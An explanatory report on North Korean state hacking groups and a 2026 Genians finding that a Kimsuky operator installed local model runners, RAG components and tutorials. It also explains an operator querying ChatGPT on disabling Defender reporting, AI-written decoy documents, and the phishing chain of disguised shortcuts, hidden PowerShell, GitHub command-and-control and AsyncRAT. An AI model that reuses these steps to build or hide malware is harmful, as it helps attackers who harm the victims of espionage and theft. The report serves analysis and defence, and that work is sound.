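# North Korean hackers' use of AI and the August 2026 warning

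## Who are North Korea's hackers, and what are they after?

North Korea's hackers work for the state, breaking into foreign computers to steal secrets and money. Since the 2010s, hacking has become one of the few ways the poor, heavily sanctioned country can reach far beyond its borders. The hackers have more recently started using large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text that can write and analyse text and code. Their use of AI drew wide press attention on 10 August 2026, when the South Korean security firm Genians reported evidence that the espionage group Kimsuky had set up tools to run such models locally, without going through an outside company.

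The hackers have two main aims, espionage and revenue. *Beyond Lazarus* (Clifford, Chavane and Vaidya, 2026), a joint study by the security firms Kudelski Security and Sekoia, traces both to the regime's search for cheap, deniable weapons against richer opponents. Kim Jong Un has called cyber operations an "all-purpose sword", to be held alongside nuclear weapons and missiles. Early operations were mostly spying and sabotage, including the destructive attack on Sony Pictures in 2014. From about that year, money became a separate aim. The hackers robbed banks, then spread ransomware (malicious software that locks a victim's files so that attackers can demand payment), and later stole cryptocurrency, including $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in 2025. The proceeds help pay for the nuclear and missile programmes that the sanctions aim to stop.

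In practice, the same group often seeks both money and intelligence. Clifford and colleagues found that nearly all the North Korean groups they track make money, some because that is their job and others, it seems, to cover their own costs. Spies steal cryptocurrency to rent servers, and operators who broke into a company for money sometimes stay to collect information. Stealing money or copying documents therefore doesn't establish whether a group's main job is theft or espionage.

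### The bodies in charge

The Reconnaissance General Bureau (RGB), North Korea's main foreign intelligence agency, does most of the hacking. The regime created it in 2009 by merging the army's reconnaissance bureau with two intelligence offices of the ruling Workers' Party. In 2026 the regime renamed it the General Reconnaissance and Information Bureau, though most published work still uses the old name. Sources disagree about its place in the hierarchy. The security researcher samczsun, in *Demystifying the North Korean Threat*, puts it inside the army's General Staff Department, while Clifford and colleagues say it reports directly to Kim, outside the normal chain of command. Both consider it important, and samczsun holds it responsible for almost all North Korean cyber warfare.

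The secret police (the National Intelligence Agency, called the Ministry of State Security until June 2026) run a smaller hacking effort against defectors, activists and South Korean organisations that deal with the North. According to Clifford and colleagues, hacking units shift to new missions soon after Kim announces his priorities at party meetings. Kim also reorganises the agencies often, which keeps them competing for his favour and makes it harder for foreign governments to work out which office ordered an operation.

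Geography adds to that difficulty because an attack will rarely come from an address in Pyongyang. According to the same study, North Korea has only 2,325 internet addresses, compared with some 345 million in China, so its operators route their traffic through other countries or live there. Many train at North Korean technical universities, and some go on to universities in China or Russia. Attribution, or judging who is behind an attack, has to rely on clues other than the address, such as reused code, rented servers, language and choice of victim.

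### Kimsuky, Lazarus and the fake remote workers

Kimsuky is the espionage group at the centre of the August 2026 warning. MITRE ATT&CK's *Kimsuky* (2019), an entry in the American non-profit MITRE's public catalogue of hacking groups and methods, dates the group's activity to at least 2012. Kimsuky first targeted South Korean government bodies, think tanks and individual experts, and later the United Nations and targets in the United States, Japan, Russia and Europe. It mostly seeks to learn other governments' views and plans on the Korean peninsula, nuclear policy and sanctions.

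Kimsuky usually begins with spear phishing, a deceptive message written for a particular person or organisation. When the target opens an attachment or follows a link, a harmless-looking decoy document holds their attention while malicious code runs. The code then contacts a command-and-control server, which the attackers use to send instructions and collect data. Kimsuky has used this access to record keystrokes, copy documents and email, and take victims' contact lists, which supply the next round of targets. Much of this work consists of writing plausible letters in several languages and reading what comes back, and LLMs are good at both.

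A leak in 2025 exposed one operator's files. *Inside the Kimsuky Leak* (2025), by the internet-intelligence firm DomainTools, describes stolen South Korean government certificates, fake login pages and code for hiding inside Linux machines. The operator had also used text-recognition software to make scanned Korean technical documents searchable. DomainTools judged that the operator was North Korean and, because the browsing history was full of Chinese sites, possibly working from China. One of its clues was a clock set to Pyongyang time, but this is limited evidence because Seoul and Tokyo keep the same time. The Korean-language material and the long-standing interest in South Korean government logins are stronger evidence.

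The second recurring name, Lazarus, began as a label for one group and has become a loose term for much of North Korean hacking. MITRE ATT&CK's *Lazarus Group* (2017), last revised in July 2026, warns that the units share staff, servers, malware and methods, so analysts struggle to attribute an operation to a particular unit with high confidence. Clifford and colleagues now divide Lazarus into six clusters. Two of them, CryptoCore and Jade Sleet, seek only money. Another, Moonstone Sleet, has used both its own ransomware and ransomware that Russian-speaking criminals rent out.

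One of the six, called Famous Chollima, covers North Koreans who get remote jobs under false or stolen identities. North Korea has long sent workers abroad to earn foreign currency, starting with loggers in the Soviet Far East. UN resolutions in 2017 banned the practice and required member states to send North Korean workers home by December 2019. A programmer who hides his nationality can get around the ban without his employer knowing. By the study's estimate, thousands now do this. Some rely on "laptop farms", addresses in the United States where an accomplice receives and runs the company's computer so that the worker appears to be in the country.

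The workers take these jobs mainly for the salary, but the job also puts a North Korean inside the company's network. It is less clear how closely these workers are connected to the hackers. Clifford and colleagues found both groups using the same exit points of virtual private networks (VPNs), services that hide where a connection comes from. This suggests a link, but unrelated customers of a commercial VPN may share the same exit point. The workers' own administrative lists are better evidence. CyberScoop, a trade publication, described a report based on these lists that placed the workers under the munitions industry, the education department and the RGB, with people moving between hacking groups, freelance work and management.

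### Why one group has several names

Hackers don't identify themselves, so a security firm groups similar traces found on its customers' machines and gives each group a name. Another firm with other customers sees a different part of the same activity and may group it differently. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Updated Cyber Threat Actor Naming System* (2026) explains that no two organisations have the same view of the threats, so exact matches between their names are rarely possible. MITRE ATT&CK likewise records "associated groups" without treating them as exact equivalents.

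Microsoft names groups after weather and uses "Sleet" for North Korean ones. The American firm CrowdStrike uses "Chollima", a winged horse of Korean legend. Google switched to names ending in "NEPTUNE" in July 2026, but keeps "UNC" numbers for clusters in the early stages of investigation. Reddy (2026) uses one of the new names in *North Korean hackers using AI coding assistant to spread malware*, which reports Google's findings on MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE, a suspected North Korean group that breaks into cryptocurrency organisations.

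In the table below, a question mark means an uncertain or partial match and a dash means that the lists compared give none.

| Microsoft | Google | MITRE | Other names | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emerald Sleet | APT43 (?) | Kimsuky | Velvet Chollima, Thallium | Espionage |
| Opal Sleet | APT43 (?) | – | Konni, Velvet Chollima | Espionage |
| Diamond Sleet | HERMIT NEPTUNE (?) | Lazarus Group | Labyrinth Chollima | Espionage, sabotage |
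| Onyx Sleet | GRASS NEPTUNE, formerly APT45 | Andariel | Silent Chollima | Espionage, ransomware |
| Sapphire Sleet | MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE, formerly UNC1069 | APT38 (?) | BlueNoroff, CryptoCore, Stardust Chollima | Financial theft |
| Jade Sleet | UNC4899 (?) | APT38 (?) | TraderTraitor (?), Labyrinth Chollima | Cryptocurrency theft |
| Citrine Sleet | UNC4736 | AppleJeus | Gleaming Pisces, Labyrinth Chollima | Cryptocurrency theft |
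| Jasper Sleet | – | – | Famous Chollima (?) | Fake remote workers |

Security organizations disagree about whether APT43 is Kimsuky. Google, which coined the name APT43, has said it refers to the group publicly known as Kimsuky, and MITRE agrees. Microsoft lists APT43 under Opal Sleet, which it tracks separately from Kimsuky. A report on "APT43" may therefore describe activity that Microsoft would assign to either group.

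MITRE matches APT38 to Sapphire Sleet alone, but Clifford and colleagues think APT38 has split into CryptoCore (which Microsoft equates with Sapphire Sleet) and Jade Sleet. An older version of Microsoft's list matched Jade Sleet to TraderTraitor and UNC4899, but the current version omits both names. The pairing of Diamond Sleet with HERMIT NEPTUNE is inferred from the six-way division of Lazarus, in which the cluster Google used to call TEMP.Hermit appears where Microsoft's scheme has Diamond Sleet. Microsoft lists no other firm's name for Jasper Sleet. CrowdStrike's labels don't help much in matching the groups either, because Labyrinth Chollima alone covers four of Microsoft's Sleets.

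### What the state itself is doing with AI

Outsiders know much less about North Korea's own AI development than about its hacking. 38 North's *North Korea’s Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains* (2026), a paper from an American research programme on the country, describes an effort that began with automation in farming, factories and logistics and has since expanded to military uses such as drones. It also describes fake remote workers who seek jobs at AI companies, where they can learn how AI is developed and sometimes steal the technology. One worker drew interest from about 20 firms in one day, all for AI development jobs. That example comes from an investigator's unpublished notes, so outsiders can't check it.

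In mid-2024, an official of South Korea's National Intelligence Service also said there were signs that North Korea was trying to develop its own generative AI, according to NK Insider's *Overseas experts worry how North Korea might use AI*. The remark, which NK Insider took from a Korean publication, did not include the underlying evidence.

The most specific claim comes from Daily NK, a Seoul-based outlet with sources inside North Korea, which reported in 2025 that Kim had ordered the RGB to set up Research Center 227 to develop hacking technology. According to the report, work began on 9 March in the Mangyongdae district of Pyongyang, and the RGB was choosing about 90 computer specialists from leading universities. They would write programs for others to use, and their tasks included developing AI-based methods of stealing information and automated tools for collecting and analysing it.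 The centre would run day and night to respond to hacking teams abroad.

All this rests on one unnamed source. Other outlets repeated the story, which does not confirm it, and SC Media's *North Korea launches hacking hub focused on artificial intelligence* added "allegedly". 38 North wrote a year later that "reporting suggests" such units are being set up near the universities that train hackers, but cited no source. The account is plausible, given how the RGB recruits and how often it reorganises. However, it covers only plans and hiring and mentions no program the centre has built or attack it has supported, so it cannot show that Kimsuky's AI work comes from there.

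### Models, the programs that run them, and RAG

Asharq Al-Awsat's *North Korean Hacking Group Builds AI Tools for Cyberattacks, Report Says* (2026) lists three programs for running AI models, Ollama, GPT4All and Msty, among the tools that Genians linked to Kimsuky. A model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters, which training has adjusted until the model can predict text well. A separate program has to load the file into memory, pass it the user's words and turn its output back into text. Ollama does this, and GPT4All and Msty add a chat window and other conveniences. Finding one of these programs on a machine indicates that someone meant to run a model, but not which one.

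Most people use hosted models, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. These run on the provider's computers, so the provider can see requests, refuse some of them and close accounts. A local model runs on the user's own machine, and no outside company sees what the user asks. Investigators can easily confuse the two because some desktop programs, such as Msty, work with either.

To run a model locally, a user needs an open-weight model, meaning one whose developer has published its parameters for anyone to download. Many companies release such models, and the strongest now come from China. The developer cannot recall copies that people have downloaded, and users can train their copies further, including to make them refuse less. Hardware limits which models a user can run, since the largest need several expensive processors, though small ones run on a good laptop.

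A model knows only what its training data contained and what the user puts in front of it. It has never seen a mailbox that someone stole last week, and the whole mailbox may be too long to paste in. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gets round this by having the model answer from passages that a search has first picked out of a chosen set of documents. It works in four steps:

1. A program splits the documents into short passages, often a few hundred words each.
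2. It indexes them. Typically a second, smaller model turns each passage into a long list of numbers, a vector, in such a way that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors.
3. When the user asks a question, the program turns the question into a vector too and retrieves the passages closest to it. A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between the question's vector *q* and a passage's vector *d*, that is, (*q* · *d*) / (|*q*| |*d*|). The nearer the result is to 1, the better the match.
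4. The program hands the best few passages to the LLM along with the question, and the LLM writes an answer from them.

Someone could ask such a system, in Korean, which officials in an English-language archive had discussed a coming round of sanctions, and get a short answer with the relevant emails attached. Companies use the same method to search their own manuals. The model's parameters don't change, so it needs no costly training, and new documents only have to go through the first two steps. The weak point is the search, because if it misses the right passage, the model may answer wrongly or make something up. The model can also misread a passage the search did find.

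In RAG of this simple kind, the model only reads and writes. An AI agent also plans several steps and uses software tools to carry them out. The surrounding program lets the model run a command or open a web page, shows it the result and prompts it for the next step. This repeats until the task is done or a person stops it. With the right tools and access, an agent can search a network itself rather than just suggest how to do it, as a chatbot can.

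## What did the August 2026 report find?

Genians found AI software on servers it links to Kimsuky, along with signs that an operator had set up some of it and was studying how to use the rest. It did not describe a finished AI tool or trace any attack to a local model. The clearest record of the operator querying an AI system involves ChatGPT, a hosted model.

The report covers Operation GitPower, Genians' name for a series of attacks that the firm considers a continuation of a Kimsuky campaign disclosed in 2023. The attackers sent malicious shortcut files disguised as documents and used the code-hosting site GitHub to deliver malware and collect data. Much of the report deals with that malware, but Genians presents the evidence of AI use as its key finding.

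### Where the evidence came from

Genians spent months tracking the campaign's command-and-control servers and analysing their logs. It concluded that the attackers also used the servers to write and test malware, manage stolen data and try out AI software. An installed program leaves files with known names in known places, which is more direct evidence of AI use than a suspicious email, since analysts can often only guess whether AI wrote it.

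Some of the evidence came from logs tied to a GitHub account in a related campaign, which the American security firm Fortinet had described in April. These logs include keystrokes, copied text, window titles and running programs from what appears to be the operator's computer. Genians doesn't explain why the operator's typing was recorded. The operator may have been testing spyware on their own machine, since one record shows a trial upload from an internal network address, containing the kind of file the malware sends after infecting a victim.

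Genians published mostly file and folder names from the servers. It did not say how it got the logs. Its analysts may have seen lists of files without being able to open all of them, which would explain why some obvious details are missing.

### Three programs for running models

Of the programs, Ollama has the strongest evidence that someone ran it. In the Ollama folder of the server's Administrator account, Genians saw a pair of authentication keys that the program creates when it first launches. The keys don't show whether that person then downloaded a model, which is the next step in running one locally. According to Ollama's documentation, the Windows version keeps downloaded models in a subfolder of the same folder, but Genians mentions neither that subfolder nor any model in it.

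Genians reported two signs of GPT4All, an installer and the folder that the program creates during installation. The installer is named "LocalDocs-Setup" and has the version number 0.4.2, although GPT4All had reached version 3.10.0 by February 2025. It may belong to a much older release or to a different program, so the folder is better evidence of GPT4All.

That folder held a database file for LocalDocs, GPT4All's built-in RAG feature, which searches folders the user chooses. *Use GPT4All to Query Documents in Local Folders*, a guide from the University of Victoria Libraries in Canada, describes a version that read only plain text and PDF files and could not summarise a single document. Even a working setup of that kind would have been better suited to searching a folder than to analysing its contents.

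Genians treats the database as direct evidence that the attackers tried to connect documents they had to an AI system. This argument depends on Genians' statement that GPT4All creates the file when a user configures LocalDocs. If the program also creates an empty database when it starts, the file proves only that GPT4All ran.

GPT4All's database has tables for the paths of the chosen folders, the time of the last update, and the file name, title and author of each indexed document, according to a copy of the program's source code on Hack Liberty's code-hosting site. Anyone who opened the database could see what the operator had put into it and when. Genians quotes nothing from these tables, so the database may have held stolen files, a few PDFs for practice, or nothing.

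A second file in the GPT4All folder lists AI models. Genians considers it an indication of which models the operator selected, but names none of them. The list may reveal little. *LangurTrace* (Jeong, Lee and Park, 2025), a study of the traces that such programs leave on a computer, found no history of model downloads in GPT4All. The model files themselves, which sit in the same folder, do show which models a user had.

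There is less evidence about Msty. Genians found its installer in the Pictures folder and the component that runs local models in the installation folder, so someone had installed Msty, but no published trace shows that they used it. Genians argues that the operator was comparing several ways of running models. This is a reasonable inference because the three programs overlap and few people would need them all.

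Jeong and colleagues at Korea University in Seoul installed these programs and several others on Windows 11, performed each kind of action at least 50 times per program, and recorded which files changed. Their results offer a way to judge how much more there was to find, and the table compares those results with the traces in the August report.

| Program | What Genians reported | Files that could show more |
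|---|---|---|
| Ollama | Keys created at first launch | A log of model downloads and requests; the models themselves |
| GPT4All | Installation folder, LocalDocs database, list of models | Saved conversations, with the full contents of any uploaded file; the models themselves |
| Msty | Installer and the component for local models | A database of conversations, models used and access keys for hosted services; copies of uploaded files |

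The operator could have deleted some of this. Jeong and colleagues deleted items through each program's own menus and then tried to recover them. They recovered nothing from GPT4All. Ollama's log still recorded all five deleted models, and Msty kept all 50 deleted uploads but none of the 50 deleted chats. Deletion could therefore explain the lack of GPT4All conversations fairly easily. It is a weaker explanation for the lack of any named model in Ollama. More likely, the investigators could not read the log, chose not to publish it, or found no model.

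### Parts for a tool, and tutorials

Besides ready-made programs, the operator had collected components for building new ones. Genians found a folder of NuGet packages, which are bundles of reusable code for Microsoft's .NET programming platform. One package, LLamaSharp, lets a .NET program run a language model on the same machine. Others help programmers build AI agents, connect a model to a document search, or call commercial services from OpenAI and Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure.

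Genians says this range of packages strongly suggests that the operator was developing an AI tool for a specific purpose. The packages are consistent with that, but they show only what the operator had collected, and Genians describes no program built from them. One package also often requires several others, so the OpenAI and Azure packages may have come with an agent framework rather than being chosen by the operator.

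The packages were in a subfolder of Pictures, which Genians interprets as an attempt to hide them. It could equally have been habit, since the operator also kept tutorials and the Msty installer under Pictures.

The same logs list two compressed archives of Whisper, a freely downloadable OpenAI model that turns recorded speech into text and can run without an internet connection. One archive was of a faster version by other developers, and a saved Korean web page explained how to use that version. Genians infers that the operator had studied the tool for practical use. This is likely, but Genians doesn't report that anyone unpacked the archives, ran Whisper or had recordings to transcribe.

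The operator had saved many Korean blog and forum pages on machine learning, including an introduction to LLamaSharp with examples, a lesson on building an image classifier and a beginner's guide to machine learning in C#. Genians calls these pages the strongest evidence for its view of how far the work had got. People who have already built a working system don't usually need a beginner's guide, though one team member may be learning what another already knows.

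### What the operator asked ChatGPT

The logs also contain traces of hosted tools and show the operator using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant. The downloads folder on the operator's computer held several installers for it. The operator edited a requirements document in Cursor, then opened a PDF in a browser to check it. The document's title combined "AI", "attack", "defence" and Pump.fun, a site where people create and trade cryptocurrency tokens. On another occasion, the operator had a data file open in Cursor while testing the malware's upload function.

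This evidence links Cursor to the attackers' working files more closely than any evidence links Ollama to them. It does not show how much Cursor's AI assistant did, because a person can write and edit in Cursor without using the AI. Genians describes the PDF as "generated" but does not publish any prompts given to the assistant or any code it produced.

Investigators could follow one question to ChatGPT through nearly every step. The operator typed it in Korean, asking how to switch off a reporting feature in Microsoft Defender, the security software built into Windows, and then put it through Google Translate. When Genians repeated the translation, it got exactly the English text that the logs had recorded on the clipboard. The next keystrokes were "paste" and "enter", in a browser window titled ChatGPT. Genians does not report the answer. In this setting, the question looks like an attempt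 to make malware harder to notice, though an ordinary system administrator might ask the same thing.

The operator also wrote a longer request, again in Korean, to have some material carefully checked for exposed personal information such as cryptocurrency wallet details, Gmail logins and website registrations. An English translation was on the clipboard. Genians thinks the wording suits an AI prompt, but found no record of anyone submitting it to an AI service. If the operator did submit it, and the material was stolen, this would be the only case in the report of someone asking a model to go through victims' data.

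Search records on one of the servers also show people translating Korean questions into English and then entering them into ChatGPT. The topics included earning foreign currency. Other searches were about where to find Bitcoin users and how hackers exploit documents. Although Genians stresses that local models keep requests away from outside companies, people in this campaign also typed questions into services run by Google and OpenAI.

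### How far the work had got

Genians places the operator in a "research and knowledge acquisition" stage, learning to fit existing AI into attacks. It found no large training datasets and no files that training or adapting a model would leave behind. The operator could still have used AI heavily, because a group can run an open-weight model without training one, and almost all companies that use AI don't train their own models. How much the operator used existing models matters more, but there is little evidence about that.

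Genians describes the attackers' use of RAG inconsistently. It refers to "actual use" in a heading, says in the text below that they "attempted" to connect documents to an AI system, and says in a later summary that they "tested" RAG. The database file is evidence of an attempt at most. Genians' claim that the activity went beyond a single experiment is better supported, because one person casually trying a chatbot would be unlikely to collect three programs for running models, a set of programming libraries and many tutorials.

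Looking ahead, Genians singles out three combinations:

- RAG with stolen documents, which could pick out the valuable parts of a large haul and save people from reading all of it.
- Speech-to-text with recorded calls and meetings, which would make stolen audio searchable.
- Agent frameworks with C# and .NET, which the attackers already use, so that they could build AI into their own tools.

The first possibility has the most support. According to Genians, the attackers managed stolen data on the same infrastructure where they had installed GPT4All, so the only thing missing is evidence that connects the two. There is also a need for it, since the Kimsuky operator whose files leaked in 2025 had already used text recognition to make scanned Korean documents searchable.

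For the second, the report has the software but no recordings. The third has some support because part of the campaign's malware runs on .NET. Genians says the frameworks clearly indicate an intent to put AI into the attackers' own tools, but they show little more than intent, because Genians found no malware that contacts a model.

Genians also lists seven server addresses without saying which of them held the AI software or whether it was all on one machine. It doesn't describe the hardware, which would determine what kind of model the operator could run. The NuGet folder included add-ons that let LLamaSharp use Nvidia graphics processors, in versions for two generations of Nvidia's software. These suggest that the operator hoped to use such a processor, but don't show that the server had one. A small model on an ordinary rented server could still answer simple questions about a set of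 documents, but slowly and with more mistakes.

The text gives no installation dates for the AI programs, so outsiders can't tell how long the operator took to set everything up or whether the work was speeding up. It is also unclear how many people were involved, since the tutorials, the ChatGPT questions and the Ollama keys could all come from one programmer or from several people with different jobs.

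### How the press reported it

Most early accounts listed the tools roughly correctly but misstated how far the work had progressed. Reuters' wire story, *North Korean Hacking Group Builds AI Tools For Cyberattacks* (2026), was the most careful. It described Ollama, GPT4All and Msty as tools for running and managing models and said the software "could help" automate attacks. The full version, carried by the Irish Examiner, added that nobody had been able to verify the findings independently. Its opening was less clear, because "built large language model tools" can easily sound as if the group had made its own models, when it had installed other people's software.

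Other outlets confused the programs with the models. TechRadar's *Experts warn North Korean hackers are increasingly using AI to build smarter*, the source of the widely shared "warning", called them "the three LLMs", and The Next Web's *North Korea's hackers are building their own AI tools* called them "open models". Treating Ollama as a model hides the fact that nobody has said which model the hackers ran, or whether they ran one.

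TechRadar also misreported speech-to-text as text-to-speech. Text-to-speech software produces artificial voices, which criminals can use to impersonate people on the phone. Whisper transcribes speech, which would help someone get through hours of recordings. The word "increasingly" in the headline has little support in the case of the local models, because undated traces can't show a trend.

The larger error was to describe preparations as capabilities already in use. The Next Web wrote that the researchers described the group automating attacks and the analysis of stolen material. The Block's *North Korea's Kimsuky integrates AI into cyberattacks targeting crypto and finance* (2026) opened by stating that Kimsuky was using local AI systems to target cryptocurrency and financial firms. The report describes finance-themed decoy documents that Genians believes generative AI produced, but it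 doesn't attribute them to a local model. Further down, The Block explained that the group was working with existing technology and not creating new models.

Some of the exaggeration may come from the company's announcement or its translation. Asia Business Daily's *Genian Analyzes North Korea's Kimsuky AI Attack Activities* said the firm had concluded that Kimsuky used its local setup to analyse stolen documents and partly automate its attacks. *North Korean Hacker Kim Sukki Launches AI-Powered Attack* (An, 2026), based on the same announcement, said only that the setup "is interpreted as an attempt" to do so, which is much closer to the published evidence. Both articles also mention signs that the operator had used Cursor to edit documents used in attacks. The report describes the editing but doesn't say whether anyone sent those documents to a victim.

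The Hacker News' *Kimsuky Builds Offline AI Stack to Boost Phishing and Automate Malware Development* (2026) had a headline as bold as the others, but it reported early on that Genians considered the group to be at a research stage and had found no sign of model training.

The OECD's *North Korean Hacking Group Uses AI Tools to Automate Cyberattacks* departs further from the Genians report than other accounts do. It is an entry in the organisation's database of AI incidents, and an AI system wrote its summary and classification. The entry replaces GPT4All with GPT-4, a hosted OpenAI model that appears nowhere in the Genians report. It also classes the case as an incident rather than a hazard, on the grounds that these activities have already caused harm. Kimsuky's spying has certainly harmed people, but nothing in the report links that harm to the AI software on the servers. The OECD notes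 that entries don't represent its official views, but any count of AI incidents from the database will include this one.

### A firm with something to sell

Genians advises organisations to worry less about how convincing a document looks and more about what happens on the computer after someone opens it. Organisations usually monitor this with endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which watches the programs on each machine for suspicious sequences of behaviour. Genians sells EDR software, and the last part of the report demonstrates it on this campaign, with screenshots. The director of its security centre, Moon Jong-hyun, also recommended EDR in the comments that An quoted.

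The firm therefore gains if customers believe that AI is making phishing harder to spot. This is a reason to be cautious about its broader claims, such as that the frameworks clearly show intent, but a weaker reason to doubt the traces themselves. The file names are specific, they match where Jeong and colleagues found the same programs storing their data, and another firm with access to the servers could check them. Genians also volunteered facts that make the story less dramatic, including the absence of model training and how little the attackers' way in had changed from Kimsuky's established methods.

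According to An, the firm has shared its findings with partners in South Korea and abroad, including a threat-intelligence network run by the Korea Internet & Security Agency, a government body. The partners may be able to compare the findings with their own data, but An reports no confirmation from any of them.

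## How did the attacks work, and how sure is the link to North Korea?

The attacks followed a pattern that Kimsuky had used for years. The victim opened what looked like a document, and hidden scripts then gave the attackers access to the computer. AI appears only in the decoy documents. There is strong evidence that the operator worked for North Korea, and somewhat weaker evidence that the group was Kimsuky.

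### From the email to the infection

The emails Genians collected asked people to claim a fee, look at legal papers, review a news article or deal with an urgent letter from an embassy. Academics and diplomats often get such requests. The attackers targeted foreign diplomatic missions and the military, security and cryptocurrency sectors.

Each email led to a ZIP archive. In the case Genians describes most fully, the archive held a Windows shortcut disguised as a PDF of the concept note for a 2026 ASEAN youth camp. A shortcut is a small file that normally opens a program or document stored somewhere else. Windows hides the .lnk extension that shortcuts have, so the victim saw a document icon and a name ending in ".pdf".

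The shortcut opened PowerShell, a scripting tool built into Windows, and passed it about 3,800 characters of partly scrambled instructions. The attackers had put about 300 spaces before the instructions, so anyone who checked the shortcut's properties would see what looked like an empty box. They also added a false description that gave the file type as "Hangul Document" (Hangul is a South Korean word processor) and the size as 2.84 KB. The file was actually about 304 KB.

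When the victim double-clicked, the script downloaded a harmless PDF from GitHub and opened it, so nothing seemed wrong. It also set up a hidden scheduled task that first ran after about five minutes and then every 30 minutes. Each time, the task fetched another script from the attackers' GitHub storage, ran it and deleted it. The attackers could change what every infected computer did by replacing that one file.

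The scripts that Genians recovered first recorded the computer's internet address, Windows version, last start time and running programs, and the attackers received the results through GitHub. This information would help the attackers tell a diplomat's laptop from a security company's test machine.

For the last stage, the attackers used AsyncRAT, a freely available program for controlling a computer remotely. They stored encrypted copies of it on GitHub under names such as "fox.png" and "lion.png", so the files looked like pictures. Several copies were set to contact an address in South Korea, but this is weak evidence of who the attackers are because anyone can rent or hijack a server there. Genians does not say how many computers were infected.

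GitHub suits this purpose because many offices allow it for programmers who need it, and its traffic is encrypted, so malware connecting to the site looks much like an employee using it.

### Where AI came in

Kimsuky has often reused documents stolen from earlier victims as decoys. Since the start of 2026, according to Genians, the attackers have also regularly used documents written by generative AI. Genians argues that these documents are polished enough to persuade people to run the malicious file. In the youth-camp attack, however, the decoy PDF opened only after the victim had clicked. A good decoy can stop a victim from calling the IT department, but the email and file name have to persuade the victim to click, and Genians offers no evidence that AI wrote those.

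The August report's evidence for AI-written decoys was circumstantial. Two English-language PDFs listed "python-docx", a Python code library for creating Word files, as their author and WPS, a Chinese word processor, as the software that made them. A script had probably produced the text, which WPS then converted to PDF. Chatbots that produce Word files often use python-docx, but programmers used it for form letters before such chatbots existed.

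The two files are timestamped 5:00:04 a.m. on 11 March and 5:00:44 a.m. on 24 March, which also suggests automation. If someone had made them by hand at random times of day, the chance of the times falling within 40 seconds of each other would be about 1 in 1,000 (80 seconds out of 86,400). A timer set for 5 a.m. is a more likely explanation, but it could just as easily have started a script that fills in a template as one that uses AI.

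Genians also points to the uniform margins, colours and tables, and to emoji in the headings, which are rare in conventional financial documents. Any template produces uniform margins. The emoji are better evidence because chatbots use them often. However, one decoy imitated material from a South Korean company that offers AI-powered investment strategies, and if the company's own documents used emoji this way, the attackers may have copied the style.

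Much better evidence came a month later. The Korea Times (2026) reported on 7 September that Genians had, for the first time, found signs of Kimsuky using an AI coding agent in its attacks. Genians' *Kimsuky Uses the AI Agent 'opencode' to Create Decoys* (2026) covers 13 malicious shortcuts from 11 to 19 August, just after the first report. The attackers had switched to more everyday business themes, such as insurance premiums, interest payments and card bills.

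Genians downloaded 29 decoys from the attackers' GitHub accounts and found that they were 11 documents saved under different names. Four of the 11 listed "opencode", an open-source AI coding agent, as the software that had made them. These four also contained unfinished text. One notice gave the payment schedule as a monthly date followed by "(temporary value)". Language models often leave placeholders like this when they lack a figure, and apparently nobody checked the documents before sending them.

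File properties are easy to change, but the attackers had no obvious reason to add the name of an AI tool. All four files have exactly the same creation time, noon in Korea on 16 August, which Genians takes as a sign of batch production. Such a round time could also mean that the script filled in a fixed date, in which case it doesn't show when the documents were made.

Genians suspects that AI was used to make another four PDFs, which an automated Chrome browser produced from web pages between 4:27 and 4:46 a.m. Korean time. Some shared more than 80% of their text, with "interest payment" swapped for "insurance premium". This is weak evidence for AI, because an ordinary template would give the same result and many businesses create invoices this way. The other three documents, two spreadsheets and an insurance form, show no particular sign of AI.

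Genians acknowledges in the follow-up that it had previously inferred AI use only from writing style and document structure. The stronger evidence therefore concerns four documents from August, not the ones behind the original warning.

The attackers also made mistakes despite using AI. Three of the 13 shortcuts failed to download a decoy and instead opened a file containing only the word "error". The hidden task ran anyway, so a victim who saw a broken document could still have been infected.

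### Fortinet's account, and an older campaign

Fortinet had described a closely related campaign on 2 April, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *GitHub Used as Covert Channel in Multi-Stage Malware Campaign*. It too began with a shortcut disguised as a document, showed the victim a PDF and fetched instructions from GitHub. The Hacker News (2026) listed six GitHub accounts that Fortinet had found. One of them, "brandonleeodd93-blip", also appears in the logs that Genians used to see into the operator's computer.

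*Phishing LNK files and GitHub C2 power new DPRK cyber attacks* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Fortinet traced the shortcuts back to 2024 and the main account, "motoralis", to 2025. Some of the other accounts sat idle for months, and "brandonleeodd93-blip" had become active only weeks before the report, apparently as a spare. The attackers kept everything in private repositories.

Fortinet's own research thus confirms that the campaign existed and that this account was part of it. The summaries of Fortinet's report don't mention AI or the operator's keystrokes, so they cannot support Genians' claims about either.

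The details of the attack chain in the August report more closely resemble those of an older campaign. Trellix's *The Coordinated Embassy Hunt* (2025) describes at least 19 emails sent to diplomatic targets between March and July 2025, many of them to embassies in Seoul. AIONCLOUD's *Kimsuky Group’s Use of GitHub C2 in Targeted Attacks Against Foreign Embassies* (2025) analyzes one of the shortcuts, which was disguised as a letter from the Polish ambassador. The table compares that campaign with the two from 2026.

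| | Embassies, 2025 (Trellix, AIONCLOUD) | Fortinet, April 2026 | Genians, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the decoy came from | GitHub | Inside the shortcut | GitHub |
| Hidden task | After 5 minutes, then every 30 | Every 30 minutes | After 5 minutes, then every 30 |
| Check for analysts' tools | None described | Yes | None described |
| Endings of uploaded file names | "XXX-kkk", "0956_info" | "Real" | "XXX-kkk", "0956_info" |
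| Remote-access program | XenoRAT | XenoRAT in earlier versions | AsyncRAT |

The file names are the best evidence of continuity. Many hackers use GitHub and scheduled tasks, but two unconnected programmers are unlikely to both choose the endings "XXX-kkk" and "0956_info". Trellix published these endings in 2025, so an imitator could have copied them, but would have gained little unless the aim was to frame Kimsuky.

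By mid-August, the attackers had begun to vary the chain. One shortcut checked for analysts' tools, much as Fortinet had described in April, and quit if it found any. Another fetched its instructions from the text-sharing site Pastebin, and its task ran every 35 minutes. All 13 shortcuts had the same false description as the youth-camp one, including the size and an October 2023 modification date, so they very probably came from the same builder.

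### North Korea, or Kimsuky in particular?

Genians links the campaign to Kimsuky partly because of how the attackers disguised compressed files. They changed the first few bytes of a file so that it looked like a text document, then restored them after the download. Genians had seen the same technique in a 2024 attack that it attributed to Kimsuky, and Trellix saw it in the embassy campaign. However, Trellix says the technique has appeared in several North Korean campaigns.

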